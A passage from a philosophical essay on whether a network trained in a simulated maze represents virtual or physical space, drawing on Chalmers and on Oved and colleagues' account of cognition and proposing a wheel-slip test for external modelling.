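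A functionalist can treat simulated space as a kind of space. Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real, although they consist of processes in a computer. An agent trained only in simulation could then be representing virtual places correctly instead of misrepresenting physical ones. If its network were moved into a robot, its states would still be about places, but physical ones instead of virtual ones.

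### Simulated walls and a real network

Oved and colleagues, who build virtual toddlers in virtual worlds, argue that for cognition an agent must treat its sensory and motor signals as coming from outside and try to explain them with a model of that outside world. On their view, a causal connection with an external world is neither necessary nor sufficient, and a brain in a vat could meet the requirement. They argue that language models do not meet it, because these models don't treat text as something a speaker meant or images as something the world caused.

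This would allow a simulated agent to have thoughts about an external world, but it would not be enough to make them thoughts about space, because the agent might explain its signals with a model that fits the duet as well as the maze. It is also unclear how to tell whether a network treats a signal as external. One possible test is to let the robot's wheels slip, so that some moves fail, and see whether the network corrects its estimate of the robot's position or continues as if every move had succeeded. Correcting the estimate would be some evidence that the network has a model it checks against the world, though it could also have learned a fixed response to slipping.

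Oved and colleagues leave open whether simulated minds are minds or are only like simulated hurricanes, which do not make anything wet. In the case of the maze agent, the hurricane comparison fits the walls better than the network. As they note of their own systems, the software that runs the agent is outside the virtual world the agent inhabits. The walls exist only in the simulation and could not stop a robot, whereas the network runs on a physical computer, and engineers could connect it to wheels without changing its connection strengths.
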